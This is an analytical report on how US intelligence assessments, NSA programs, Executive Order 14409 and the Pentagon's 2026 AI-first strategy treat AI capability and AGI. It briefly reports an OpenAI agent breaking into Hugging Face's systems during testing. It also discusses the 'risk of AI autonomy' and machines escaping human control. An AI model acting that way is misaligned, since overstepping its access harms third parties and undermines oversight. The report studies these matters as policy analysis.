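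Chemical weapons are the most serious item in that list, but the analysts said the least about them. They didn't name a country or group that might use AI in this way, or give a probability or date. They wrote far more about drug discovery. Developing a new medicine takes more than ten years and billions of dollars on average, and machine-learning models can predict how a compound might behave in the body, so chemists spend less time in the laboratory on compounds that won't work. This treatment is incremental in the sense used here because the software speeds up a job people already do, although the same method would presumably help somebody looking for a poison.

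ODNI called generative AI a means of "discovering and designing novel technologies" that could strengthen a country's strategic position. If AI speeds up invention in general, it would be a transformative capability, because the country that has it could advance faster than others in many fields at once. ODNI may have had this in mind, but it did not say how large the effect might be or when it might arrive.

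Elsewhere, the 2024 report describes what particular governments were doing with AI. China's army was researching it for missile guidance, finding and identifying targets, and autonomous systems. A Chinese state-owned enterprise had signaled it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI. Russia was making deepfakes and working on ones that could fool experts, and the analysts thought people in war zones might be among the most valuable targets. The only time frame for AI appears in a passage on repression, where the analysts judged that governments were likely to use generative AI against critics living abroad "during the next several years".

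### 2025: AI as a Chinese and Russian tool

The first assessment under the second Trump administration is organized by adversary, beginning with drug cartels and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Unlike the 2024 report, it has no general section on technology. AI appears only under China and Russia, mainly in short sections on each country's technology.

ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" is the analysts' term for very high confidence, and here it applies to the existence of the strategy. They did not estimate its chance of success. China could become the most influential AI power through cheap, widely used models and rules that other governments copy, even if American laboratories kept the more capable systems. The 2030 date is Beijing's target, and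 the statement does not depend on AI continuing to improve.

The analysts listed mostly familiar uses of AI by China, and repeated word for word the previous year's sentence calling Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. The new points were that China was experiencing a "boom" in generative AI, with many domestic models appearing quickly, and that its army "probably" planned to use large language models for deception, fake news and imitating people online. As a recent example, the analysts cited pro-China accounts that in 2024 had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up American arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion.

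According to the assessment, Russia was using "nascent" AI on and off the battlefield, for example in deepfakes and in equipment for stopping drones in Ukraine. The analysts expected AI to improve Russian tactics in a future conflict with the United States or its allies.

The annual threat assessments contain no instructions, so they can be examined by how much AI would have to improve for each threat to materialize, rather than by whether an order would still make sense after AGI. The threats in the 2025 report would require almost no improvement. Models available in 2024 could already produce false personas, deepfakes and synthetic newsreaders, and the danger was that Beijing or Moscow would use them more often and hide them better. This focus on existing capabilities is sensible for a document with a one-year horizon.

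### 2026: a section of its own

The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2026 assessment began treating AI as a subject in its own right. Its chapter on technological challenges, which covers AI and quantum computing, comes directly after the chapter on threats to American territory and before those on military, space, cyber and nuclear dangers. The assessment calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" that lets machines simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy.

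This description of AI, the broadest in any of the three reports since 2024, is loose enough to cover both a customer-service chatbot and an AGI, since both would simulate comprehension. The analysts also wrote that global interest in AI "shows no signs of slowing", but they made no claim about the pace of research. They came closest to explaining why models improve in a paragraph on advanced chips, which allow companies to train the largest models on enormous amounts of data. They repeated that China aims to replace the United States as AI leader by 2030, and credited China with a large pool of talent, extensive data, state money and a drive to spread AI through its economy.

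The assessment's AI section says that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, "marking a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", a claim that had not appeared in the earlier reports. It does not identify the conflicts, armies or systems involved. The conflicts could include Ukraine, Gaza or the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which had begun two weeks before the report's cut-off date of March 14.

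Three pages later, in the chapter on military threats, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that "the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". The two statements can be reconciled, since the tools of war may change a great deal while surprise and mass still matter, but more probably they differ because different people drafted them. The military chapter is more specific. It reported that both sides in Ukraine now devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks because of remotely operated and autonomous weapons. It also forecast that drones, commercial satellite images and AI together would bring real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries. That could have very large effects, but it means more countries getting an ability that a few already have. Neither passage depends on AI becoming more capable than it was in early 2026.

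The assessment calls it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. After listing military and intelligence uses of AI, it adds that these applications need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. These warnings are unusual for a threat assessment because the danger comes from the technology itself, whoever owns it, and because the applications include helping analysts find patterns in huge datasets, which American agencies plainly want for themselves.

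The phrase "maintain control of the machines" more likely refers to failures such as a drone picking the wrong target than to the AGI concern that systems will escape human direction. The sentence about autonomy directly follows a mention of uncrewed vehicles, cyber operations and data analysis, and the proposed remedy is engineering before wide deployment, as it would be for any weapon. The timing is a little odd under either reading, since the same paragraph reports that armies have already used AI in war.

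| Assessment | Where AI appears | Abilities described | Time markers for AI | AGI, superintelligence or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Under China and Russia, and in sections on disruptive technology and on repression | Missile guidance, target detection, surveillance, deepfakes, drug discovery; possibly computer viruses and new chemical weapons | "Next several years", for repression abroad | No mention |
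| 2025 | Under China and Russia only | Deception with language models, fake news anchors, deepfakes, surveillance, antidrone equipment | 2030, for China's aim; "coming years", for influence operations | No mention |
| 2026 | Its own section near the front, with brief mentions in the military chapter and under China | Help with targeting and decisions, analysis of large datasets, new ideas for analysts; possibly weapons design, cyber operations and more autonomous vehicles | 2030, for China's aim; "coming years", for wider impact | No mention of AGI or superintelligence; calls for human control and warns of the "risk of AI autonomy" |

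### What disappeared

AI moved up in the 2026 report, but several of the harms that earlier analysts had connected with it dropped out. The clearest case is interference in American politics. In 2024 ODNI wrote that Russia was considering how to affect that year's vote and might use generative AI to reach Western audiences. It also wrote that China was experimenting with the technology and that Chinese propagandists had reportedly targeted candidates on TikTok. In 2025 ODNI still had sections on "malign influence", its term for covert efforts to sway foreign opinion, and described both the artificial news anchors and Russia's interest in elections. The 2026 report has no such section and does not discuss foreign interference in American elections, with or without AI, although voters were to choose a new Congress that November.

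The 2026 report also omits deepfakes, Russia's use of AI and the Chinese army's plans for language models. Its chapter on cyber threats describes Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers over more than a page without mentioning AI. The statement that AI might "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations" appears only in the AI section. AI-designed chemical weapons were already absent from the 2025 report. The 2026 analysts warned that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats, but did not connect this with AI.

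None of these omissions seems to reflect a finding that AI was less capable than the analysts had thought. Deepfakes, for example, had not become harder to make. The agencies may have concluded that AI made little difference to the 2024 election, which would have been a reasonable ground for dropping the subject. If so, they did not publish that conclusion, and it would not explain why they also left out the Chinese army's plans.

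### Capability or priorities

The changes between 2024 and 2026 may reflect a shift in analysts' views of what AI can do, or a new administration's different interests in what it reads.

The general section on disruptive technology, which had carried the broadest claims about AI, disappeared in 2025, even though that year's report described a Chinese boom in generative models. Attention to AI therefore did not follow its progress, as it roughly should have if the first explanation were right. Other parts of the intelligence community were still interested in AI that year. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, publishes its own threat assessment, and HSToday's *DIA Releases 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* quotes its opening, which puts AI first in a list of technologies "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict". That was probably a year before the wider community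 wrote, in 2026, of a shift in the nature of warfare.

The wording of the 2026 section also counts against the first explanation. Intelligence analysts use terms such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how sure they are of their judgments. ODNI used both about Chinese AI in 2025. The 2026 AI section uses neither, and it doesn't otherwise state the likelihood of what AI will be able to do. It reads like background for members of Congress, with some policy mixed in, such as the claim that leadership in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage". Analysts who had revised their estimate of future AI would normally have said how confident they were in the new one.

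The second explanation accounts well for 2025. That year's report was organized around adversaries, which left no place to discuss a technology apart from the countries using it. Climate change and white supremacist violence lost their sections in the same year as disruptive technology, and health security remained mainly in criticism of China. A new judgment about AI could not have caused all of these changes. *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), a summary by the law firm Steptoe for its business clients, calls the report narrower in scope than its predecessors and points out that transnational criminals had moved to the top.

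A change of president cannot explain the change in 2026, however, because the same administration produced both reports. Its priorities may have shifted between them. The Pentagon published its "AI-first" strategy two months before the 2026 assessment, and much of the assessment's AI section concerns the race with China for leadership, which was also a White House theme. The analysts may also have given AI more space because it had been used in wars. That would reflect a new judgment about AI's capabilities, but only about what it had already done.

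Priorities and the layout of the document therefore explain most of the changes in how the assessments treat AI, and what analysts had seen on the battlefield may explain some of the rest. The public texts contain very little evidence that the agencies had raised their expectations of future AI. They may have done so in private, as the Council ends every foreword by offering policymakers further information "in a classified setting". That information could plausibly include an estimate of when China might build AGI, which need not affect the published reports.

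## Intelligence agencies as testers of frontier models

The annual threat assessments deal with adversaries, but since 2023 the NSA has worked on American models, first to protect them from foreign spies and then to measure how dangerous they are. An agency that builds a test for a dangerous ability presumably thinks some model will soon pass it, so this work can reveal expectations that the assessments leave out.

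### Protecting models from theft and sabotage

In 2023, the NSA treated AI as one more product to keep secure. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced its AI Security Center that year. The center grew out of a study and consolidated the agency's work on AI security, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. Nakasone wanted it to study threats to AI and help supply national security systems and defense contractors with more secure AI.

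Congress wrote the center into law in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. The next year's act became law in December 2025, and its section 6601 requires the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, as Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. A trained model is essentially a file of parameters, and a spy who copies the file gets the model's abilities without paying for the training. American models were already worth stealing in 2025, so the requirement would make sense whether or not AGI was near, and it is weak evidence of what Congress expected.

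President Trump expanded the center's role on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Defense, energy and intelligence officials had 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships between the center and willing companies. The partnerships could include sharing intelligence on threats, helping vet employees, staging mock attacks and strengthening data center security. One stated aim was to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. Edwards (2026) noted in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*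 that the advisory named six companies.

The memorandum begins with a forecast that AI "will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. The more ordinary instructions that follow cover faster purchasing, more computing power, training and testing. They use the statutory definition of AI, which does not specify a level of ability. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, which may contain more specific expectations.

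### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In May, The Washington Post had reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump postponed a signing planned for May 21, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China, as Biometric Update recounts in *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The postponed draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. The final order allows up to 30, Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

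The order set these main deadlines:

| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems and Pentagon networks | Committee on National Security Systems; secretary of defense | July 2 |
| Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies, and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
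| Form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | Treasury, consulting the NSA and CISA | July 2 |
| Develop a classified benchmark and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to those models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |

The benchmark is a set of scored tasks that measures "advanced cyber capabilities", so the tasks presumably include finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a covered frontier model.

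The drafting leaves unclear what the NSA director decides. One sentence covers setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers, and the next provides that "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the director decides when to share the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the text as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It objects that no outside party would catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. The wording seems to fit the threshold decision best, but most accounts assume that the director also rules on individual models.

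Under the framework, developers may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. In the order, the 30 days come before this limited release, although some press accounts say they come before the later public release.

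The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. Participation is voluntary, but the designation can't be declined, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model or provide new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing appropriations.

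### What the agencies have done since

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, telling civilian agencies to stop relying mainly on fixed severity scores to prioritize software flaws. CISA linked the change to AI's ability to speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, according to Biometric Update.

On August 3, the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal its contents, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed it with companies the next day. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

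Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and log who used them. The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the meeting they were considering adding them. Even then, Chinese laboratories would be out of reach, because the framework depends on developers who want the US government's goodwill, according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

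The government was reviewing models before it had a framework. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively off the market, and worked with the company on security before allowing them back. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave it early access to a cyber model. The action against Anthropic is stronger evidence of official concern than the order, because it interrupted commercial sales. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, so concern about the models' abilities may not have been the only motive.

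It is unclear whether the new program has tested any unreleased models. On August 27, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba did not say whether a developer had given the agency such a model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

Meanwhile, the government's civilian testers have become less visible. The Commerce Department's center for AI standards used to publish evaluations of frontier models. By November it had stopped publishing them and had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center still writes guidance, and in October it worked with CISA and the NSA's AI center, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training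 and testing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But because the benchmark is classified and the evaluations are unpublished, outsiders have less evidence of what officials think the models can do.

### What a capability threshold assumes

Early access suggests more strongly than a threshold does that officials expect a sudden jump in hacking ability, since steadily improving models would also cross a threshold eventually. If officials expected hacking ability to rise slowly, they could test each model after release and fix the weaknesses it exposed. A 30-day head start is useful mainly if a single release could give attackers an advantage before defenders have time to respond.

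The order does not mention AGI, and its benchmark measures hacking ability, not generality. A program that could only break into computers would qualify. A model that planned military campaigns better than any general staff would qualify only if it were also good at hacking, though it probably would be. The phrase "national security risks" in the new framework might again cover some of the other dangers in President Biden's 2023 order, but outsiders cannot tell without a definition.

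On the third of the five tests, planning for a sudden jump, the order goes further than the Pentagon strategies of 2018 and 2023 because it names a trigger and makes particular officials responsible for watching for it. The planned response is narrow: a covered model gets a government review and perhaps a select group of early users, but nothing in the order requires the Pentagon to reconsider its forces, plans or staffing. The order would still make sense if AGI arrived, but a voluntary month of cyber testing would address only a small part of the problem.

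Two reported features of the framework suggest that officials weren't planning for the most dangerous cases. First, it leaves out open-weight models. That would be strange if officials expected the next one to be catastrophic, because a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it. Competition probably explains the omission better than any forecast. *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said on the day of the White House meeting that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Second, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which assumes that the danger begins at release. In July, however, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own testing.

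Cairncross called for a flexible structure instead of a regulatory regime, which he said would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished making it. He was arguing against regulation, so the figure is hardly a measured forecast of AI progress. But progress would also make a fixed threshold outdated, so the order tells the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark.

### The NSA as a user

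Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release, was probably the immediate reason for the order. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. Other developers soon had models with similar abilities. On June 22 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk".

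Current and former officials told The New York Times, according to Defense One, that the NSA was also experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks. They said it was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The administration later lifted the restrictions.

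Kosiba said in August that the NSA wanted "access to all the models" and that the "transformative change" was in "what these models can actually do". He was describing existing models, and he expected people to keep checking their output for compliance with the law. His remarks are good evidence that the NSA found the models of 2026 useful, but weak evidence of what it expected from those of 2030.

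The NSA therefore has two interests in the same models. It helps judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need special handling, and it may want to use that model against foreign networks. The second interest gives it the expertise to design a realistic test, but also a reason to want early access even when the risk to the public is modest, so a broad threshold would not necessarily mean it was alarmed.

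### Ordinary security work, or something new?

A skeptic could say that none of this reveals much about the future of AI, because the NSA's job includes defending networks and therefore testing tools that can break into them. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect infrastructure. Even a critic of the order, Hickok (2026), called it "on its face" a cybersecurity measure in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The Congressional Research Service compared covered models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which governments have long treated as having both civilian and military uses.

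Governments don't usually ask to examine a company's general-purpose product before its first customers get it, but early access to AI models was not new in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's standards institute test major models before release. The change was to give an intelligence agency a leading role, make the standard secret and let the government help choose the first outside users. Hickok objected mainly to this combination of powers. The change shows that officials had come to see some commercial models as a security concern from the moment of release. That assumption is stronger than any in the 2023 strategy, though it is still about hacking.

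An episode in December 2026 supports both sides. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography in use. In March the annual assessment had discussed the breaking of encryption as a danger from future quantum computers. In December the NSA described the AI discoveries, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the three offices expected the abilities to spread to criminals and adversaries, The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Because of the AI discoveries, agencies were to hurry their move to the stronger encryption already planned as a defense against quantum computers, and isolate systems they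 could not fix at once.

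## "AI-first" in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's workforce to use the newest AI models it could get. His six-page memo, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth set more than half a dozen firm deadlines, compared with one in the 2023 strategy. The shortest was seven days, and he wanted the first demonstrations by July. Almost five months after the memo, the White House asked the NSA to help identify dangerous frontier models.

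### The months before the memo

CDAO moved under the research and engineering office in August 2025 as part of a wider reorganization, according to an account published by George Washington University. The move put Emil Michael, the under secretary and the Department's chief technology officer, between CDAO and the deputy secretary. By February 2026, CDAO had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI, and its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

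In November 2025 Michael cut the Department's list of Critical Technology Areas, its priority fields for research, from 14 to six. Applied AI was only one of the six, which also included hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and biomanufacturing. Two months later Hegseth made AI the basis for reorganizing the whole Department, and he mentioned the six areas only to tell the people working on them to keep up the pace.

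GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models, opened on December 9. Google's Gemini for Government was the first of several models planned for it, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Google expected people to use it for unclassified tasks such as onboarding new employees. Michael also expected it to be used for intelligence analysis and conflict simulations, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025).

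The system launched abruptly. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and people in at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). A memo from Hegseth cleared up the confusion and said he expected every member of the Department to log in, learn the system and use AI every day.

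### What Hegseth ordered

The Department issued the strategy on January 9 as one of three coordinated memos, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The strategy centers on seven "Pace-Setting Projects".

| Project | Purpose | Existing work it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite combat units with technology developers to find, test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI | Tactical experiments |
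| Agent Network | Build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes | Staff work at a headquarters |
| Ender's Foundry | Develop better simulations faster, with constant feedback between developers and users | War games and training |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Weapons development |
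| Project Grant | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" whose results the Department can interpret | Positioning forces and signaling to rivals |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff the leading American models, at all classification levels | Office work and research |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for building and deploying agents quickly and securely | Administration |

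Each project has one leader and a sponsoring organization. The leaders were to show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael. These reviews restored some of the senior attention to CDAO's work that the August move had put at risk. The intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by July 9. Every service, combatant command and defense agency also had 30 days to pick at least three projects to follow the first seven, and CDAO was to rank all the projects by speed and impact.

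The best-known order concerns what Hegseth called "AI model parity". He told CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The main obstacle is getting an authority to operate, a formal decision to accept the security risks of running software on a military network. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley, the head of CDAO, said such approvals can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date.

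Hegseth therefore tried to ease the approvals as well. He told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and asked CDAO and the chief information officer to make offices accept one another's security approvals. He justified the haste by saying that delay was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Data owners lost some of their power to refuse to share data. The services and agencies had 30 days to give CDAO catalogs of their data and the ways to access it. CDAO may now direct the release of any Department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denies a CDAO request must justify the denial to Michael within seven days. The 2023 strategy had the same aim but let the services and agencies tailor the plan.

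Hegseth also required each service chief and combatant commander to name an official to develop AI alongside ways of fighting, and required the Joint Staff to report on this work every quarter. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a budget review, which gives planners a reason to include AI whether or not it helps.

Hegseth wanted models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications, and he gave the Department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" wording into its contracts for AI services. In February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its models on the platform would support all lawful uses, while Anthropic's insistence on limits led to its dispute with the Pentagon. Together with the 30-day rule, the wording can cover models that do not exist yet, so a company that signs may be agreeing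 in advance to every lawful military use of whatever it releases during the contract.

### Which AI the memo assumes

Hegseth opened the strategy by predicting that AI-enabled warfare and AI-enabled development of new capabilities "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Near the end, he explained that being "AI-first" requires the Department to ask how it would have designed its workflows, tactics and operational concepts "if current AI technology existed when they were created", and then rebuild them accordingly.

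The prediction depends less on better technology than it seems to. Military writers usually distinguish the nature of war, which they consider constant, from its character, which changes with weapons and organization. Radio changed the character of war, and the AI of 2026 might do the same if armies spent ten years learning to use it. Hegseth probably did expect better models, because he went on to describe a race fueled by "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". But he did not say how much better they would become, so his sentence is compatible with AGI in 2030 or no AGI at all.

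The second passage explicitly assumes the AI available in January 2026. Suppose that analysts at a headquarters read reports all night, a team turns their findings into slides, and the commander hears a briefing at seven. If the headquarters merely adds AI to this routine, software drafts the slides. If it redesigns the routine, it may drop both the slides and the fixed briefing time, because the commander can question the system at any time while the analysts check its answers and look for what it missed. Both versions could use the same model. Similarly, electricity brought factory owners modest gains until they rearranged their machines to suit it.

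Hegseth was therefore asking for a transformed organization, which is different from expecting AI to have transformative capability. The two passages are also in tension, because if models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day", as he wrote, a headquarters rebuilt around January's models will soon be out of date.

His remedy was to require program managers to buy modular systems with open interfaces, so that another company can replace one component without help from the main contractor. This works well if a new model does the old model's job better, but less well if it can do most of the headquarters' jobs, because the system would still be divided into components based on the old model's limits.

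### Applying the five tests

All the one-time deadlines in the memo fall within about six months, and the recurring duties, such as the monthly reports, have no end date. Hegseth expected the race in military AI to last for the "foreseeable future", but he assigned no tasks specifically for the 2030s. Judging by their timing, the orders rest on expectations about AI over a year or so.

The abilities he described go well beyond the dashboards of 2023. Agents would help at every stage from campaign planning to strikes. Open Arsenal is the boldest case, and its meaning depends on what counts as a weapon. If analysts learn how a new enemy radar works, software might plausibly produce an update for an American jammer within hours. A new missile would take longer because, even with very intelligent AI, factories would still have to build it. Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense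 Logistics Agency, said in October that some weapon parts take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The slogan makes most sense as a goal for software, and that goal does not require AGI.

The strategy only partly prepares for a sudden jump in AI capability. The 30-day rule would give the Department a much more capable model quickly. But CDAO's metrics cover speed, usage and effect on missions, and no office has to consider whether a new model calls for different forces or plans. The closest requirement is for quarterly reports on AI in warfighting. The memo also mentions a fund, the Joint Acceleration Reserve, but Hegseth wanted it to speed up adoption in the immediate term, not to prepare for a surprise.

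The 30-day rule also has a gap, because the 30 days begin at public release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so the period would never have begun for that model. If a laboratory built AGI and kept it for its own use, the rule would give the Department no claim to it. Hegseth evidently assumed that companies would keep selling their best models to the public, as they largely were in January.

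The memo does best on the test of authority. It names responsible officials, gives them deadlines and lets a board override the Department's own rules. Funding is a separate question, though Hegseth named funds that Congress had already provided.

As with the 2023 strategy, the data orders would still be useful if AGI arrived, but the AI talent plans due within 60 days would be much less useful. The redesign around current AI would also lose its purpose, since the new workflows would be built around the limits of weaker models. Hegseth never mentioned AGI. He may have thought that the redesign would prove worthwhile before AGI came, or he may not have considered the question.

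The memo can plausibly be read as treating AI as transformative. Hegseth rejected adding AI to existing work, demanded new ways of fighting and wanted the models replaced continually. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published at the National Defense University, interprets the memo as making AI "a central pillar of national power". The 30-day rule is the best evidence for this view, because if progress were slow, a six-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one and the hurry would add risk for little gain.

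However, the seven projects cover work that armed forces already do: planning, targeting, deterrence, training, weapons development and paperwork. The memo's rule about replacing models also fits fast, steady improvement better than a leap in capability. A planner who expected a leap would want to know which parts of the force it might make obsolete, but Hegseth did not ask for that assessment. The memo's view of capability is still incremental, but it rests on a stronger assumption than the 2023 strategy did, namely that commercial models will keep improving so fast that a few months' delay matters.

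### The classified annex and the National Defense Strategy

Hegseth wrote that special initiatives in classified annexes, including one sent separately with the memo, would also speed up. The wording suggests that the annexes mainly list projects, perhaps ones that would reveal targets or intelligence sources, rather than forecast AI progress. But a secret project could easily rest on a bolder assumption about AI than the seven public ones do.

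The 2026 National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon released two weeks after the memo, sets priorities for the whole force. It focuses on defending the American homeland, deterring China, making allies carry more of the burden and expanding the defense industry. It mentions AI only briefly, chiefly as one of the new technologies that should help the industry produce more. The drafters may have left the subject to Hegseth's memo. But if the Department's leaders believed that AI would redefine military affairs within ten years, the strategy was the natural place to consider which ships, aircraft and bases would lose their value. Its brevity on AI is better evidence that they expected incremental change than any omission from the memo, which was meant to prompt action in 2026.

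### Demonstrations and the 30-day target

The Department launched Agent Network in June with its regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The system builds on Palantir's software for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's existing platform for battlefield data and targeting. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The system does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders make every decision. This role is narrower than "kill chain execution" suggested in January.

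The Department was still recruiting help for other projects shortly before the deadline. In mid-June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported a Navy hackathon in San Diego where service members and technology companies would build software for Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. The Department does not appear to have published the results of the demonstrations due on July 9, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven projects met the deadline, even though the strategy promised "measurable outcomes".

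The Department missed the 30-day target in the two clearest cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available on GenAI.mil in April, and Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public sector business, said that users were getting it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Users had already had a preview version for several weeks, so counting from the preview might put the delay closer to the target.

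OpenAI's models took longer. The company announced in February that ChatGPT would join the platform. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a launch date that also slipped. ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, arrived on August 31. ChatGPT users started with version 5.4 and would get 5.6 "soon", according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work cited in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (DefenseScoop, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July, so the 30 days had already passed.

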